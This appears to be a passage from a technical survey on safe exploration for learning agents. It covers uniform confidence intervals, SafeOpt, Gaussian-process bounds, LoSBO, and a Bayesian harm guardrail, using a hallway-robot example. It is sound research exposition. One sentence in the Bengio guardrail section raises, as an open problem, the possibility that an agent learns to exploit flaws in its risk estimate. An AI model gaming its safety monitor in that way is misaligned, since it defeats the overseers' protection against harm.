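For ordinary active learning, Cohn and colleagues consider approximations that are too large or too small. If the approximation contains the whole region of disagreement and more, the learner wastes some questions. With complicated function classes, it may contain nearly all situations, and then choosing questions this way is no better than choosing them at random. If the approximation covers only part of the region, they advise changing it from round to round so that the learner eventually asks about everything. Leaving parts out temporarily does no harm in their setting because the learner takes no actions in the meantime, but an agent using SABRE would already be acting on those parts.

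### Keeping what has been ruled out

Moving the region around also conflicts with SABRE's proof, which assumes that the region of disagreement only shrinks. The proof adds up the disagreement that each batch of labels removes, and this total cannot exceed the amount at the start. If settled actions could return to dispute, the total would have no limit, and the agent could use every batch on the same few questions. The epochs also rely on this property, because what the agent knows after one epoch about its first action must still hold while it learns about its second.

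The exact check has this property automatically, since each label adds a constraint and removes none. A refitted model doesn't, because training on the larger dataset produces new functions whose predictions can fall outside the range of the old ones. Even correct confidence intervals can shift. Suppose an action's true safety value is 0.5. The first interval runs from 0.2 to 1.4, so the check clears the action. With more data, the interval runs from −0.1 to 0.9 and the action is in dispute again, although both intervals contain the true value.

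The usual repair is to keep only the values that every interval so far has allowed, here 0.2 to 0.9. SafeOpt, an algorithm that tunes a system while testing only settings it has judged safe, does this. *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* (2025) explains that SafeOpt intersects the intervals because it needs a safe set that never shrinks. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018) proves that intersecting the intervals keeps the lower limits from falling, the upper limits from rising, and the safe set from shrinking.

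*Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) makes a simpler repair by keeping every setting the algorithm has ever cleared. That would preserve clearances in SABRE, but actions already classified as unsafe could return to dispute and use up labels again. Intersection preserves both the clearances and the unsafe classifications.

An intersection contains the true value only if all the intervals do. If ten independent intervals each have a 95% chance of containing the true value, all ten contain it only about 60% of the time. If a method instead guarantees a 95% chance that all its intervals contain the true value at once, their intersection has the same guarantee. *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* (2022) credits this observation to Darling and Robbins in 1967.

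If the check is unsound, intersection can lock in a mistake. For example, the three-model ensemble in the hallway wrongly clears speed 3.5 when the true threshold is 3.2. Its predicted safety values at that speed run from 0.5 to 3.5. The owner then labels speed 4.5 unsafe, and retraining produces thresholds of 3.1, 3.3 and 4.2. The new range at 3.5 runs from −0.4 to 0.7. Under this range alone, the robot would lose its clearance. But intersecting it with the old range gives 0.5 to 0.7, so the robot is still cleared to drive at 3.5.

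Suppose the owner next labels speed 4.1 unsafe and retraining gives thresholds of 3.1, 3.2 and 3.4. The range at 3.5 is now −0.4 to −0.1, which does not overlap with the earlier intersection. An empty intersection proves that at least one of the ranges was wrong. A cautious agent would then withdraw the clearances that depend on the affected model and request labels. But the agent detects the error this way only if later data contradict it, which may never happen for a hazard in a neglected part of the house.

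Intersecting old and new intervals is also valid only if the safety function stays the same. If the owner buys a fragile rug and changes the rules, actions cleared earlier should no longer count as safe. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) notes that intersections are particularly likely to become empty when the true value drifts. One response is to discard the old data, but this can suddenly replace a precise estimate with a very uncertain one. The method in *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* (2024) instead widens the old interval to account for possible change, then intersects it with the new one. Its safe set can therefore shrink, and the algorithm stops if no safe actions remain.

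### Data that depend on the agent's own decisions

The exact check works for any set of correct labels, however the agent obtained them. A statistical interval holds only with some probability, which depends on how the data were generated.

A substitute check must stay valid when the agent repeats it as data arrive. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) explains that an ordinary confidence interval is valid only for a sample size fixed in advance. An agent that recalculates its intervals after every batch and acts as soon as one indicates that an action is safe has many chances to be misled by a chance fluctuation. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that, with high probability, contain the true value at every sample size. In a simulation in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, ordinary intervals missed the true value at many points in the run. The confidence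 sequence was about twice as wide as those intervals for samples of 100 to 100,000, a moderate loss of precision.

The agent's decisions also affect which situations enter the data, because earlier labels shape its policy, the policy determines which states it meets, and the owner labels only the disputed actions in those states. The labelled set is therefore not a random sample. Sridharan and Yoo handle this with a regression method whose total squared error stays below a known bound with high probability, even if an adversary chooses the situations. They keep every function whose total squared distance from the method's predictions is within that bound, so the true function stays in the set with high probability. To clear an action, however, the learner must find the most dangerous value that any function in the set gives it, which for neural networks is as intractable as the exact check.

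### How much of the guarantee survives

Bennett and colleagues suggest that safety may still "mostly hold" with a reasonably accurate substitute. SABRE's proof can be used to test this, although neither of the following bounds appears in their paper.

Suppose that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the check clears no unsafe action in any state the agent could reach, at any stage of the run. When this holds, every permitted policy is safe and the original argument still applies, so the guarantee of no unsafe actions holds with probability at least 1 − δ instead of with certainty. If the other three conditions also hold well enough to prove that SABRE finds a good policy, and that proof has its own failure probability of δ, the agent is both safe and close to optimal with probability at least 1 − 2δ. Sridharan and Yoo prove a similar statement with 1 − 3δ. In runs where the check clears an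 unsafe action, nothing limits the number of unsafe actions the agent takes.

Often a designer knows much less, perhaps only that each action the agent takes has a probability of at most η of being unsafe. Over N episodes of H steps, the expected number of unsafe actions is then at most ηNH, even if the errors depend on one another, because expected values add up. The probability that at least one action is unsafe is also at most ηNH by the union bound, since the chance of at least one event is no more than the sum of the events' individual chances.

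The table applies these bounds to a run of 35,000 decisions, the length of SABRE's experiment. The last column assumes that errors occur independently at exactly the stated rate.

| Error rate η | Expected unsafe actions, at most | Guaranteed chance of none | Chance of none if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 35 | no guarantee | almost 0 |
| 0.0001 | 3.5 | no guarantee | 3% |
| 0.00001 | 0.35 | 65% | 70% |
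| 0.0000014 | 0.05 | 95% | 95% |

With η = 0.0001, at least 99.99% of the agent's actions are safe on average. But SABRE's guarantee is that a run contains no unsafe actions, and with independent errors, about 97% of runs would violate it. For a 95% chance of meeting the guarantee, a "reasonably accurate" check could make only one error in 700,000 decisions, a rate of 0.05/35,000, or about 0.0000014.

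It is also unrealistic to assume that mistakes are independent, since an uncorrected mistake tends to recur whenever the agent returns to the same place. An average of 3.5 unsafe actions per run could mean that 99 runs in 100 have none and the hundredth has 350. The average may be what matters for a robot that occasionally bumps into a chair, but if the robot could fall down a staircase, its owner will care more about the chance that it falls at all.

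The rate η applies to the actions the agent takes. It may be higher than the check's error rate on typical test cases, because an agent that optimizes reward does not choose at random among the cleared actions. The risk also keeps growing after training, whereas the exact check's guarantee does not weaken with use. A robot that makes one decision per second for an hour a day reaches 700,000 decisions in about 194 days.

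## How do uniform confidence intervals decide which actions are safe?

Uniform confidence intervals limit the chance that a check makes any mistake during a whole run, as SABRE's guarantee requires. An action is safe if its safety value g(s, a) is at least 0, and the interval for that value runs from a lower limit ℓ(s, a) to an upper limit u(s, a). The check clears an action when ℓ(s, a) ≥ 0, rules it out when u(s, a) < 0, and otherwise leaves it in dispute.

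The proof that this rule is sound takes two lines:

1. With probability at least 1 − δ, ℓ(s, a) ≤ g(s, a) for every state and action at once.
2. Whenever that is true, every cleared action has g(s, a) ≥ ℓ(s, a) ≥ 0, so it is safe.

The proof does not depend on how the agent chooses among the cleared actions or on what kind of model produced the intervals. The only hard part is finding intervals that satisfy line 1.

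### Covering one action or all of them

Most statistical software gives pointwise intervals. A pointwise 95% interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value at one state-action pair chosen in advance. Across 1,000 pairs, about 50 intervals miss the true value on average. A miss wrongly clears an action only if the action is unsafe and its whole interval is at or above zero, so many of the 50 may be harmless. But if faster moves clean more floor, the robot vacuum chooses the fastest speed that passes the check, and that speed is more likely than a slower one to have passed only because its interval is too high.

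With a finite number of pairs, a designer can use the union bound to make all the intervals hold together with at least 95% probability. For 1,000 intervals, each gets a failure probability of 0.05/1,000. If the errors are normally distributed, this widens each interval from about 2 to about 4.1 standard errors on either side. If the designer recomputes all the intervals after each of ten batches of labels and they must hold every time, each needs about 4.6 standard errors on either side.

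This method fails when the number of possible states is unlimited, as it practically is for a robot that observes its surroundings with a camera. Each interval's share of the failure probability would shrink to zero, and the intervals would become infinitely wide. The designer then needs an assumption that relates the safety value at one point to the values at other points.

### Gaussian-process intervals

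In Gaussian-process regression, a kernel provides this tie. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of points are jointly normal. The kernel k(x, x′) gives the covariance between the values at x and x′, where each x stands for a state-action pair. The model starts with a mean of zero everywhere and updates it using noisy measurements y of the function. Let K be the table of similarities between the measured points, k(x) the list of similarities between x and each of those points, and λ the noise variance that the model assumes. The updated mean and variance at x are

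μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ k(x)

Suppose the robot has measured a safety margin of 2 for one action, λ is 1, and each action has similarity 1 to itself. For an action with similarity 0.9 to the measured one, the formulas give a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.77. For an action with similarity 0.1, they give a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of almost 1, so the measurement barely reduces the uncertainty about that action.

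The interval is μ(x) ± β · σ(x). If the safety function really were a random draw from the Gaussian process, β = 2 would give pointwise coverage of about 95%. Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, drop that assumption and treat the function as fixed but unknown. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the intervals contain the true values at all points and after every measurement if

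β = B + R √(2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)))

The symbols have these meanings:

- B is an upper bound on the function's RKHS norm, the measure of how irregular it is relative to the kernel.
- R limits the noise. Large errors must be no more likely than under a normal distribution with standard deviation R.
- γ is the maximum information gain, which is the most that the measurements so far could have revealed about the function if the learner had placed them as informatively as possible.
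- δ is the probability of failure that the designer accepts.

The two terms of β correspond to two sources of error. Regression pulls its estimates towards zero, which causes an error of at most B · σ(x) even without noise. The noise adds an error of at most N · σ(x), where N summarizes all the noise so far and is the same for every x. A single bound on N therefore covers every point at once, and the number of states does not appear in the formula. Chowdhury and Gopalan contrast this with an earlier result by Maillard that covered only one fixed point.

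Suppose an action has μ = 0.8 and σ = 0.3, with B = R = 1, γ = 5 and δ = 0.05. Under the common choice β = 2, the interval runs from 0.2 to 1.4 and the check clears the action. The rigorous multiplier is

β = 1 + √(2(5 + 1 + 3.0)) ≈ 5.2

and the interval runs from about −0.8 to 2.4, so the action stays in dispute. To clear it with the same mean, σ would have to fall to about 0.15. If the robot measures only this action, that takes about 42 measurements, whereas 10 are enough for σ = 0.3.

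The example requires 42 measurements partly because γ is calculated for the most informative measurements possible. *Safe Guaranteed Dynamics Exploration with Probabilistic Models* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of the bound that replaces γ with a quantity computed from the points actually measured. With that version, about 25 measurements of the same action would be enough.

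How fast γ grows depends on the kernel. For a linear kernel with d features, it grows as d · ln T, where T is the number of measurements. For the squared exponential (Gaussian) kernel, the known upper bound grows as (ln T)ᵈ⁺¹, where d is the number of inputs. Going from 100 to 10,000 measurements multiplies that expression by 8 with two inputs and by 2,048 with ten. The intervals are therefore most useful when a few well-chosen inputs describe the situation. A designer must also know B, which is often impossible in practice.

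### SafeOpt, the model algorithm

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, the best-known safe learning algorithm, which relies on uniform confidence intervals. SafeOpt looks for the best setting of a system while testing only settings whose performance stays above a threshold h. It has been applied to electrical stimulation of the spinal cord, where the goal is strong muscle activity and bad settings can be painful. The measured muscle activity serves as both the reward and the measure of safety.

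SafeOpt starts from a seed set of settings that are known to be safe. It also needs a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how much the response can change per unit of distance between settings. In each round it does the following:

1. It updates the Gaussian process and intersects each new interval with the earlier ones.
2. It clears a setting x′ if some setting x that is already safe satisfies ℓ(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h, where d is the distance between them.
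3. Among the cleared settings, it identifies those that might be the best and those that might lead to new clearances. A setting belongs to the second group if its upper limit, taken as the true value, would clear something new.
4. It tests whichever of these settings has the widest interval.

The clearing step works the same way for the hallway robot if it can measure its safety margin. The true margin is 5 minus the speed, so L = 1. Suppose speed 1 is known to be safe, and repeated measurements there give an interval from 3.4 to 4.6 for the margin. The margin falls by at most 1 per unit of speed, so every speed up to 4.4 is safe. The robot can then measure at 4.4 and use that result to clear slightly higher speeds. If it can learn margins only to within 0.1, it will stop at 4.9.

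SafeOpt's theorem makes the same two guarantees as SABRE's, but only with high probability. With probability at least 1 − δ, every setting SafeOpt tests is safe, and after enough rounds it finds a setting within ε of the best one it can safely reach. The bound on the number of rounds grows with the number of reachable settings and with 1/ε². SafeOpt may be unable to reach settings on the far side of an unsafe gap because, unlike SABRE, it learns only from settings it has tested.

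Sui and colleagues used an older multiplier, √(2B + 300γ ln³(t/δ)) after t measurements, where B bounds the squared norm. With B = 1, γ = 5, δ = 0.05 and t = 100, it is about 810. Showing that the action with a mean of 0.8 is safe would then take more than a million measurements of that action. Chowdhury and Gopalan's formula made the rigorous interval narrow enough to be useful.

Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with GP-UCB, which uses Gaussian-process intervals to find high rewards but ignores safety. They tested both on random functions, ratings of 1,682 movies, and muscle responses of rats to spinal stimulation. GP-UCB soon chose unsafe options in both the movie and the spinal stimulation tests. SafeOpt explored a large part of the reachable set and very rarely made unsafe movie recommendations. The random functions came from the same Gaussian process that the algorithm assumed, so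 this test shows what happens when the assumptions are true.

Sui and colleagues also describe a variant that drops L and counts a setting as safe whenever its own confidence interval lies above the threshold. A designer would use this rule with SABRE, and later researchers often adopted it because L is hard to estimate.

Later work removed several of SafeOpt's restrictions. Berkenkamp (2016) extended it to several safety constraints at once, so a robot can maximize one quantity while keeping others within limits. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* reports better performance and faster convergence for a broad class of safety functions. Both methods still explore the entire safe set, even when the best setting lies in a part already known.

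*Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) avoids this waste with an algorithm called GoOSE, which lets any ordinary learning method suggest an action. If the intervals do not show that the action is safe, GoOSE takes safe measurements that are informative about it until it can either confirm that the action is safe or discard it. GoOSE also handles actions that change the state, and rejects a state if the agent could not safely leave it. In simulations with terrain maps of Mars, where a rover had to avoid steep slopes, GoOSE found its first safe path with 30% of the measurements that an earlier method needed. For these experiments, Turchetta and colleagues set β to 3 by hand instead of using the value from their theorem.

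Prajapat and colleagues consider an agent that does not know how its actions will change the state and cannot restart after a failure. They keep every model of the environment that stays within all the confidence intervals so far. The agent follows a plan only if the plan is safe under all of those models and ends in a known safe region. They prove that, with high probability, the agent stays safe and learns enough in finite time to perform close to optimally. They demonstrate the method on simulated car racing and drone flight.

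### Yes-or-no labels do not fit the formula

The Gaussian-process theorem assumes that each measurement equals the true value plus noise that averages out to zero. SABRE's labels are exact and take only two values. Suppose the hallway threshold is 5, so the margin is 4 at speed 1 and 0.1 at speed 4.9. The owner answers "safe" (+1) in both cases. As a measurement of the margin, +1 is 3 too low at speed 1 and 0.9 too high at speed 4.9. Asking again gives the same answer, so the errors never average out and the theorem does not apply.

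The designer could instead estimate f⋆ itself, whose values are +1 and −1. The labels then contain no noise, so R = 0 and β = B. But f⋆ jumps at the boundary between safe and unsafe actions. As in the exact kernel check, this jump means that a finer grid of speeds requires a larger norm bound, here B, and therefore wider intervals.

A logistic signal model avoids the mismatch by assuming that the owner sometimes gives different answers to the same question. The probability of the answer "safe" is

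P(safe) = 1 / (1 + e^(−g(s, a)))

The probability that the owner says "safe" is 50% at the boundary, 88% at g = 2 and 12% at g = −2. We can therefore determine the numerical value of g from how often the owner says "safe". Sridharan and Yoo show that online logistic regression satisfies the conditions of their theory under such a model.

A logistic model of the owner's answers requires many more labels. At an action with g = 0.4, the owner says "safe" about 60% of the time, and it takes roughly 90 answers for a pointwise 95% interval to exclude 50%, whereas one exact label would be enough. The model is also false for an owner who always answers consistently, because such answers would require infinitely large values of g, which a bounded g cannot take. So a logistic model helps when people disagree or hesitate near the boundary, but it does not make SABRE's noiseless labels fit the theory.

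Another approach is to estimate the probability of a "safe" answer directly and allow an action if the lower limit on that probability is at least 50%. Chowdhury and Gopalan's formula applies with R = 1/2, but that value is for the noisiest case, where the answer is as random as a coin toss. An answer that is "safe" 99% of the time has about a twenty-fifth of that variance. *Open Problem* (2024) lists finding tighter intervals for kernel models with yes-or-no feedback as an unsolved problem. *Generalized Kernelized Bandits* (2025) proves a bound that depends on the noise variance and lets the learner update its limit on that variance as data arrive. Variance-dependent intervals should help most when the owner's answers vary only close to the boundary.

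### Intervals for any function class

Sridharan and Yoo's method, which keeps every function close enough to a regression method's predictions, does not require a kernel. If ẑᵢ is the prediction for the state-action pair xᵢ, and ρ is the known bound on the total squared error, the learner keeps the set

Gₜ = { g in G : Σ (g(xᵢ) − ẑᵢ)² ≤ ρ }

For a finite class, ρ can be proportional to the logarithm of the number of functions. For a linear class with d features, it can be proportional to d · log T after T rounds.

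The learner uses Gₜ to form two sets of actions. The pessimistic set contains the actions that every function in Gₜ classifies as safe, and the optimistic set contains those that at least one function classifies as safe. If the true function is in Gₜ, every action in the pessimistic set is safe and every safe action is in the optimistic set. A standard learning algorithm proposes an action from the optimistic set, and a second step converts it into one from the pessimistic set. With a linear constraint, this step can shrink the proposed action until it is in the pessimistic set. For example, if a robot's proposed speed of 6 is not in the pessimistic set, the robot would slow down to the highest speed that is.

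For linear constraints and linear losses, Sridharan and Yoo prove that the total loss over T rounds exceeds that of the best safe action by an amount that grows roughly as √T. The bound for the best earlier algorithm grew as T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, √T is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000.

The learner must start with some safe actions that are also informative. Suppose the constraint is linear and the only action known to be safe is doing nothing, represented by a vector of zeros. Every linear function gives that action the same value, so taking it reveals nothing and the learner can never safely try anything else. Sridharan and Yoo's lower bound generalizes this example to any learner that can know everything about its safe actions and still be unable to establish that a better one is safe. If the constraint only has to hold on average over time, the learner can avoid this obstacle by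 choosing actions from the optimistic set, but it will sometimes take unsafe ones.

To decide whether an action x is in the pessimistic set, the learner must solve

minimize g(x) over all g in G, subject to Σ (g(xᵢ) − ẑᵢ)² ≤ ρ

Sridharan and Yoo use negative values for safe actions, so this is a maximum in their notation. The problem differs from the exact check only in its constraint, which limits a sum of squared errors instead of requiring agreement with every label. It is convex and easy to solve for a linear class, but as hard as the exact check for a neural network.

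Gaussian-process intervals avoid this search because their minimum has a formula. With λ = 1, the interval μ(x) ± β · σ(x) is exactly the range of g(x) among functions that satisfy

Σ (g(xᵢ) − μ(xᵢ))² + ‖g − μ‖² ≤ β²

A uniform interval therefore still requires searching a function class, so it is practical only when the extreme values over that class can be computed. These are largely the same classes for which the exact check is tractable. The interval's main advantage over the exact check is that it tolerates noise. Sridharan and Yoo describe their result for general classes as non-constructive and leave practical algorithms beyond the linear case to future work.

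### How quickly can the intervals shrink?

Even with unlimited computing power, a learner may need too much data. Sridharan and Yoo's bound on lost reward depends on the eluder dimension, which measures how many situations in a row can each remain uncertain despite what was learned from the earlier ones. Two functions nearly agree on a list of points if the square root of their total squared difference over those points is at most ε. A new point depends on the list if any two functions that nearly agree on the list also differ by at most ε at the new point. The eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which no point depends on the ones before it, with dependence measured at some accuracy no finer than ε.

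The order in which the owner labels points can greatly affect how many labels are needed. In the hallway with threshold functions on a grid of 100 speeds, if the owner labels speeds in increasing order and every answer is "safe", each label leaves the next speed in doubt. A binary search needs only about seven labels. *Understanding the Eluder Dimension* (Li, Foster and colleagues, 2021) gives threshold functions on n points as an example with eluder dimension n, which is 100 here. The eluder dimension thus describes a worst case that SABRE can sometimes avoid by having the owner label the middle of the disputed range.

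For linear functions, the eluder dimension stays small. *Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty* (2025) quotes a bound on it by Russo and Van Roy. For two features, with weight and feature vectors of length at most 1, the bound is about 68 at ε = 0.1 and 112 at ε = 0.01, so making ε ten times smaller less than doubles it. For kernel classes, Li and colleagues cite a result that the eluder dimension is equivalent to the information gain, which also widens Gaussian-process intervals.

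The eluder dimension can be much larger for neural networks. Li and colleagues prove that it can be exponential in the number of inputs even for a linear function followed by a single ReLU. Because a ReLU turns negative values into zero, such a function can be zero everywhere except in a narrow range of directions. A high-dimensional space has room for exponentially many of these ranges without overlap, and measuring the function in one gives no information about its values in the others.

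*Provable Model-based Nonlinear Bandit and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) independently proves that the eluder dimension of two-layer networks is at least exponential in the input dimension, even if their weights stay small. It also shows that sequential Rademacher complexity, which determines how well a learner can predict the values it encounters, grows only polynomially for these networks. A network can therefore predict well with a reasonable amount of data while the functions that fit the data still disagree widely about new actions, so low prediction error on past data is weak evidence that a new action is safe.

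These results affect learning speed but not safety. A learner that could compute the pessimistic set for a network would still be safe, but most actions might stay in dispute for an impractically long time. The bounds are also worst cases, and networks trained on real hazards may do better. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the eluder dimension had been proved small mostly for finite sets of inputs, linear functions and generalized linear functions, though it also describes other classes with a small dimension.

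One way to obtain an interval formula for networks is to make them extremely wide. As a network's width grows without limit, training it in small steps becomes equivalent to regression with a fixed kernel, called the neural tangent kernel, so a designer can use μ(x) ± β · σ(x) with that kernel. The equivalence is only approximate for a finite network, so a rigorous interval needs either an additional error term or a network whose width grows with the amount of data. It still requires a bound on the safety function's norm. Because the kernel stays fixed during training, the network does not learn new features in this regime, although learning them is one of the main reasons to use a network.

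### A bound over plausible hypotheses

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) applies the same pessimistic idea to theories of how the world works. Each theory predicts the observations and assigns every proposed action a probability of harm. The learner starts with a prior probability for each theory and updates it to a posterior probability as data arrive.

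Averaging the theories' predictions, weighted by posterior probability, can understate the risk of an action. Suppose ten theories are equally probable. Nine predict that the action is harmless, and the tenth predicts a 90% chance of harm. The average is 9%, but if the tenth theory is correct, the true risk is ten times higher. Bengio and colleagues therefore use the highest risk that any sufficiently plausible theory predicts.

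They rank the theories from most to least probable. A theory counts as plausible if its posterior probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all theories ranked above it. With posteriors of 0.60, 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02 and α = 0.05, the first three theories are plausible and the last is not. Let p be the prior probability of the true theory. Bengio and colleagues prove that if α < δ · p, then with probability at least 1 − δ, at all times and for all actions,

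true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm among the plausible theories

The proof relies on the true theory's posterior being unlikely to fall far; with probability at least 1 − δ, it never falls below δ · p. The probabilities of any group of theories sum to at most 1, so a theory whose posterior stays above α always counts as plausible. The theorem allows the data to depend on the agent's earlier decisions, as they do in SABRE. It assumes that the list of theories is finite or countable and includes the true one with a positive prior, which is a form of realizability.

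With noiseless labels and a uniform prior over finitely many safety functions, this bound reduces to the exact check. Functions that contradict a label have zero posterior probability. The rest are equally probable, and all of them stay in the plausible set when α is small enough for the theorem to apply, so the plausible set is the version space. The Bayesian bound can thus be seen as extending the exact check to noisy labels and non-uniform priors.

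Bengio and colleagues tested the bound in a game with ten actions and up to 25 steps. Each action has ten yes-or-no features, and its average reward depends on an unknown list of ten zeros and ones. A reward above a certain level causes an explosion that ends the game. Before each step, a guardrail blocks the actions whose estimated risk of explosion exceeds a limit. Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 games for each version of the guardrail.

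When α was close to 1, the guardrail blocked few actions and explosions were frequent. When α was close to 0, it blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions but little reward. Intermediate values performed about as well as averaging over the theories. There are 1,024 possible lists, each with the same prior, so the theorem gives a 95% guarantee only if α is below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. With α that small, the guardrail blocks too many actions to be useful.

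For larger values of α, the estimate exceeded the true risk much more often overall than the theorem guarantees, but Bengio and colleagues found that the overestimates came mostly from less dangerous actions. When an action's true risk was 50%, the estimate was usually too low if α was large. The limit on risk per step matters too. If every action had a 10% risk, an agent would have a 93% chance of an explosion within 25 steps, and even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many explosions at a 10% limit.

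A computer can examine all 1,024 theories in this game, but not every possible setting of a large neural network. Bengio and colleagues suggest training a network to estimate the posterior probabilities and search for cautious theories. They note that finding the plausible set is much harder than estimating the posterior. They list the effect of approximation errors as an open problem, including the possibility that an agent learns to exploit flaws in the risk estimate.

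## What if the assumptions behind the interval are wrong?

Chowdhury and Gopalan's multiplier β guarantees coverage only if the designer has chosen a suitable kernel and has valid bounds R on the noise and B on the safety function's RKHS norm. Any error in B directly affects the interval's width. With R = 1, γ = 5 and δ = 0.05, as in the earlier example, B = 1 gives β ≈ 5.2. An action with an estimated safety value of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.12 then has a lower limit of about 0.17, so it passes the check. But if the true norm is 4, the valid multiplier is about 8.2 and the lower limit is −0.19, so the action should have stayed in dispute.

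Designers rarely know B, and rigorous intervals can be too wide to permit any exploration, so they usually set β by hand. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), Fiedler, Menn and colleagues list versions of SafeOpt with β fixed at 2, 3 or 4, and they know of no earlier implementation that used a rigorous value. *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (2025) reports that engineers take the same shortcut in predictive control, where a controller plans ahead with a learned model.

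### How often do hand-set intervals fail?

Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 random functions with norm 10 from a Gaussian kernel and drew 10,000 noisy data sets from each. Even though the regression used the correct kernel, the intervals with β = 2 missed the function somewhere in about 27% of the data sets. The standard deviation was 39 percentage points, which suggests that the intervals were reliable for many functions and failed most of the time for others.

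Since many misses are harmless, Fiedler and colleagues also ran SafeOpt itself. They ran each algorithm 10,000 times on each of 100 functions with norm 10, using 20 tests per run. The versions with a stated B used a rigorous multiplier with δ = 0.01. The last column shows how far the chosen setting was above the safety threshold, as a share of the best possible.

| Algorithm | Runs that did not start | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Final performance |
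|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, B = 2.5 (too low) | 3.16% | 0.86% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, B = 10 (correct) | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, B = 20 (too high) | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0.018% | 0% | 0% | 90.90% |

With B = 2.5, a quarter of the true norm, the average violation rate was below the permitted 1%. But the guarantee is supposed to hold for every function, and for the worst one the rate was 13%. A designer has a single unknown function and can't tell whether it is one of the bad cases, so a good average on a benchmark does not show that a value of B is safe.

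A very large B is also impractical. The correct bound prevented violations, but almost a third of the runs never got started, and doubling the bound raised that share to 68%. The designer cannot find a good constant by trial and error either, because a failed trial may be the accident the method is supposed to prevent.

### Why data alone cannot supply the norm

Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known mathematical descriptions of the RKHS norm, including one that treats it as a kind of energy that penalizes rapid variation. Except in trivial cases, they found no way to turn realistic knowledge about a system into a numerical upper bound on the norm.

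Measurements provide only lower bounds. If a noiseless measurement gives a safety value of 2, and each action has similarity 1 to itself, the function's norm is at least 2. If a second action with similarity 0.9 to the first has value 1, the smallest norm that fits both measurements is

√((2² + 1² − 2 · 0.9 · 2 · 1) / (1 − 0.9²)) ≈ 2.7

These two measurements disprove a bound of 2.5, but they don't show that 3 is high enough, since the function could vary more sharply elsewhere.

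The kernel may also be wrong. A Gaussian kernel's length scale sets how far apart two inputs can be while their values remain closely related. Fiedler and colleagues point out that a function may belong to the class for one length scale but not for another. If the function is outside the class for the chosen length scale, no value of B makes the theorem apply.

### Replacing the norm with a limit on the slope

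LoSBO, the algorithm in the last row of the table, is Fiedler and colleagues' alternative. It does not use the Gaussian process to decide what is safe. The designer supplies a Lipschitz constant L, as in SafeOpt, and a limit E on the size of any measurement error. After measuring y at a safe setting x′, LoSBO clears every setting x for which

y − E − L · d(x′, x) ≥ 0

This is SafeOpt's rule for clearing an action with a threshold of zero, but it uses y − E as the lower limit at x′ instead of the bottom of a Gaussian-process interval.

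In the hallway, where the true margin is 5 minus the speed, L is 1. If the robot measures a margin of 4.2 at speed 1, with an error of at most 0.3, LoSBO clears every speed up to 4.9. If the designer wrongly set L to 0.8, LoSBO would clear speeds up to almost 5.9 from the same measurement, including unsafe ones.

If L and E are valid, LoSBO's safety is certain rather than probable. The designer can then tune β freely, because it affects only which safe setting the algorithm tests next. There is no proof that LoSBO finds good settings, and Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it could fail to explore properly in unusual cases. Their experiment also gave LoSBO an advantage, because they computed L from the true function and added 10%, which a real designer could not do.

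LoSBO also needs numerical measurements. A yes-or-no label of "safe" shows only that the margin is at least zero, so with SABRE's labels the rule would classify no action as safe except the labelled one.

### Estimating the norm from random functions

Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, keep the norm but estimate it again after each measurement:

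1. They generate 1,000 random functions that fit the measurements so far, apart from noise, and vary randomly elsewhere.
2. They calculate the norm of each function and sort the results.
3. They discard some of the largest norms and use the largest remaining one as B.
4. A neural network also estimates the norm. Its estimate can raise B but never lower it, and the guarantee does not depend on it.

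If there are m random functions, the method may discard the r largest norms as long as

Σᵢ₌₀ʳ (m choose i) γⁱ (1 − γ)ᵐ⁻ⁱ ≤ κ

In this formula, γ (not the information gain here) is the accepted probability that the true norm exceeds the estimate, and κ is the accepted probability that the sample of random functions was unrepresentative. Tokmak and colleagues used γ = 0.1 and κ = 0.01, which let them discard close to 80 of the 1,000 norms. With more measurements, the random functions vary less, so the estimate becomes tighter.

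In a test on 200 functions with norms from 1 to 10, the estimate was too low for two functions. Tokmak and colleagues also compared their algorithm with SafeOpt on a function with norm 5. SafeOpt made unsafe tests with B = 1, and with B = 25 it stayed safe but did not find the best setting in time. Their algorithm stayed safe and found the best setting. It also improved the reward without violations in six simulated control tasks, and tuned the controller of a real pendulum in 30 safe steps.

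The proven guarantee is weaker than these results. With δ = 0.01, the theorem states with 99% confidence that the whole run is safe with a probability of only 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%. It also assumes that the norms of the true function and the random functions come from the same probability distribution. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this is a prior belief about the true function. If real hazards are sharper than the random functions, the estimated norm may be too low.

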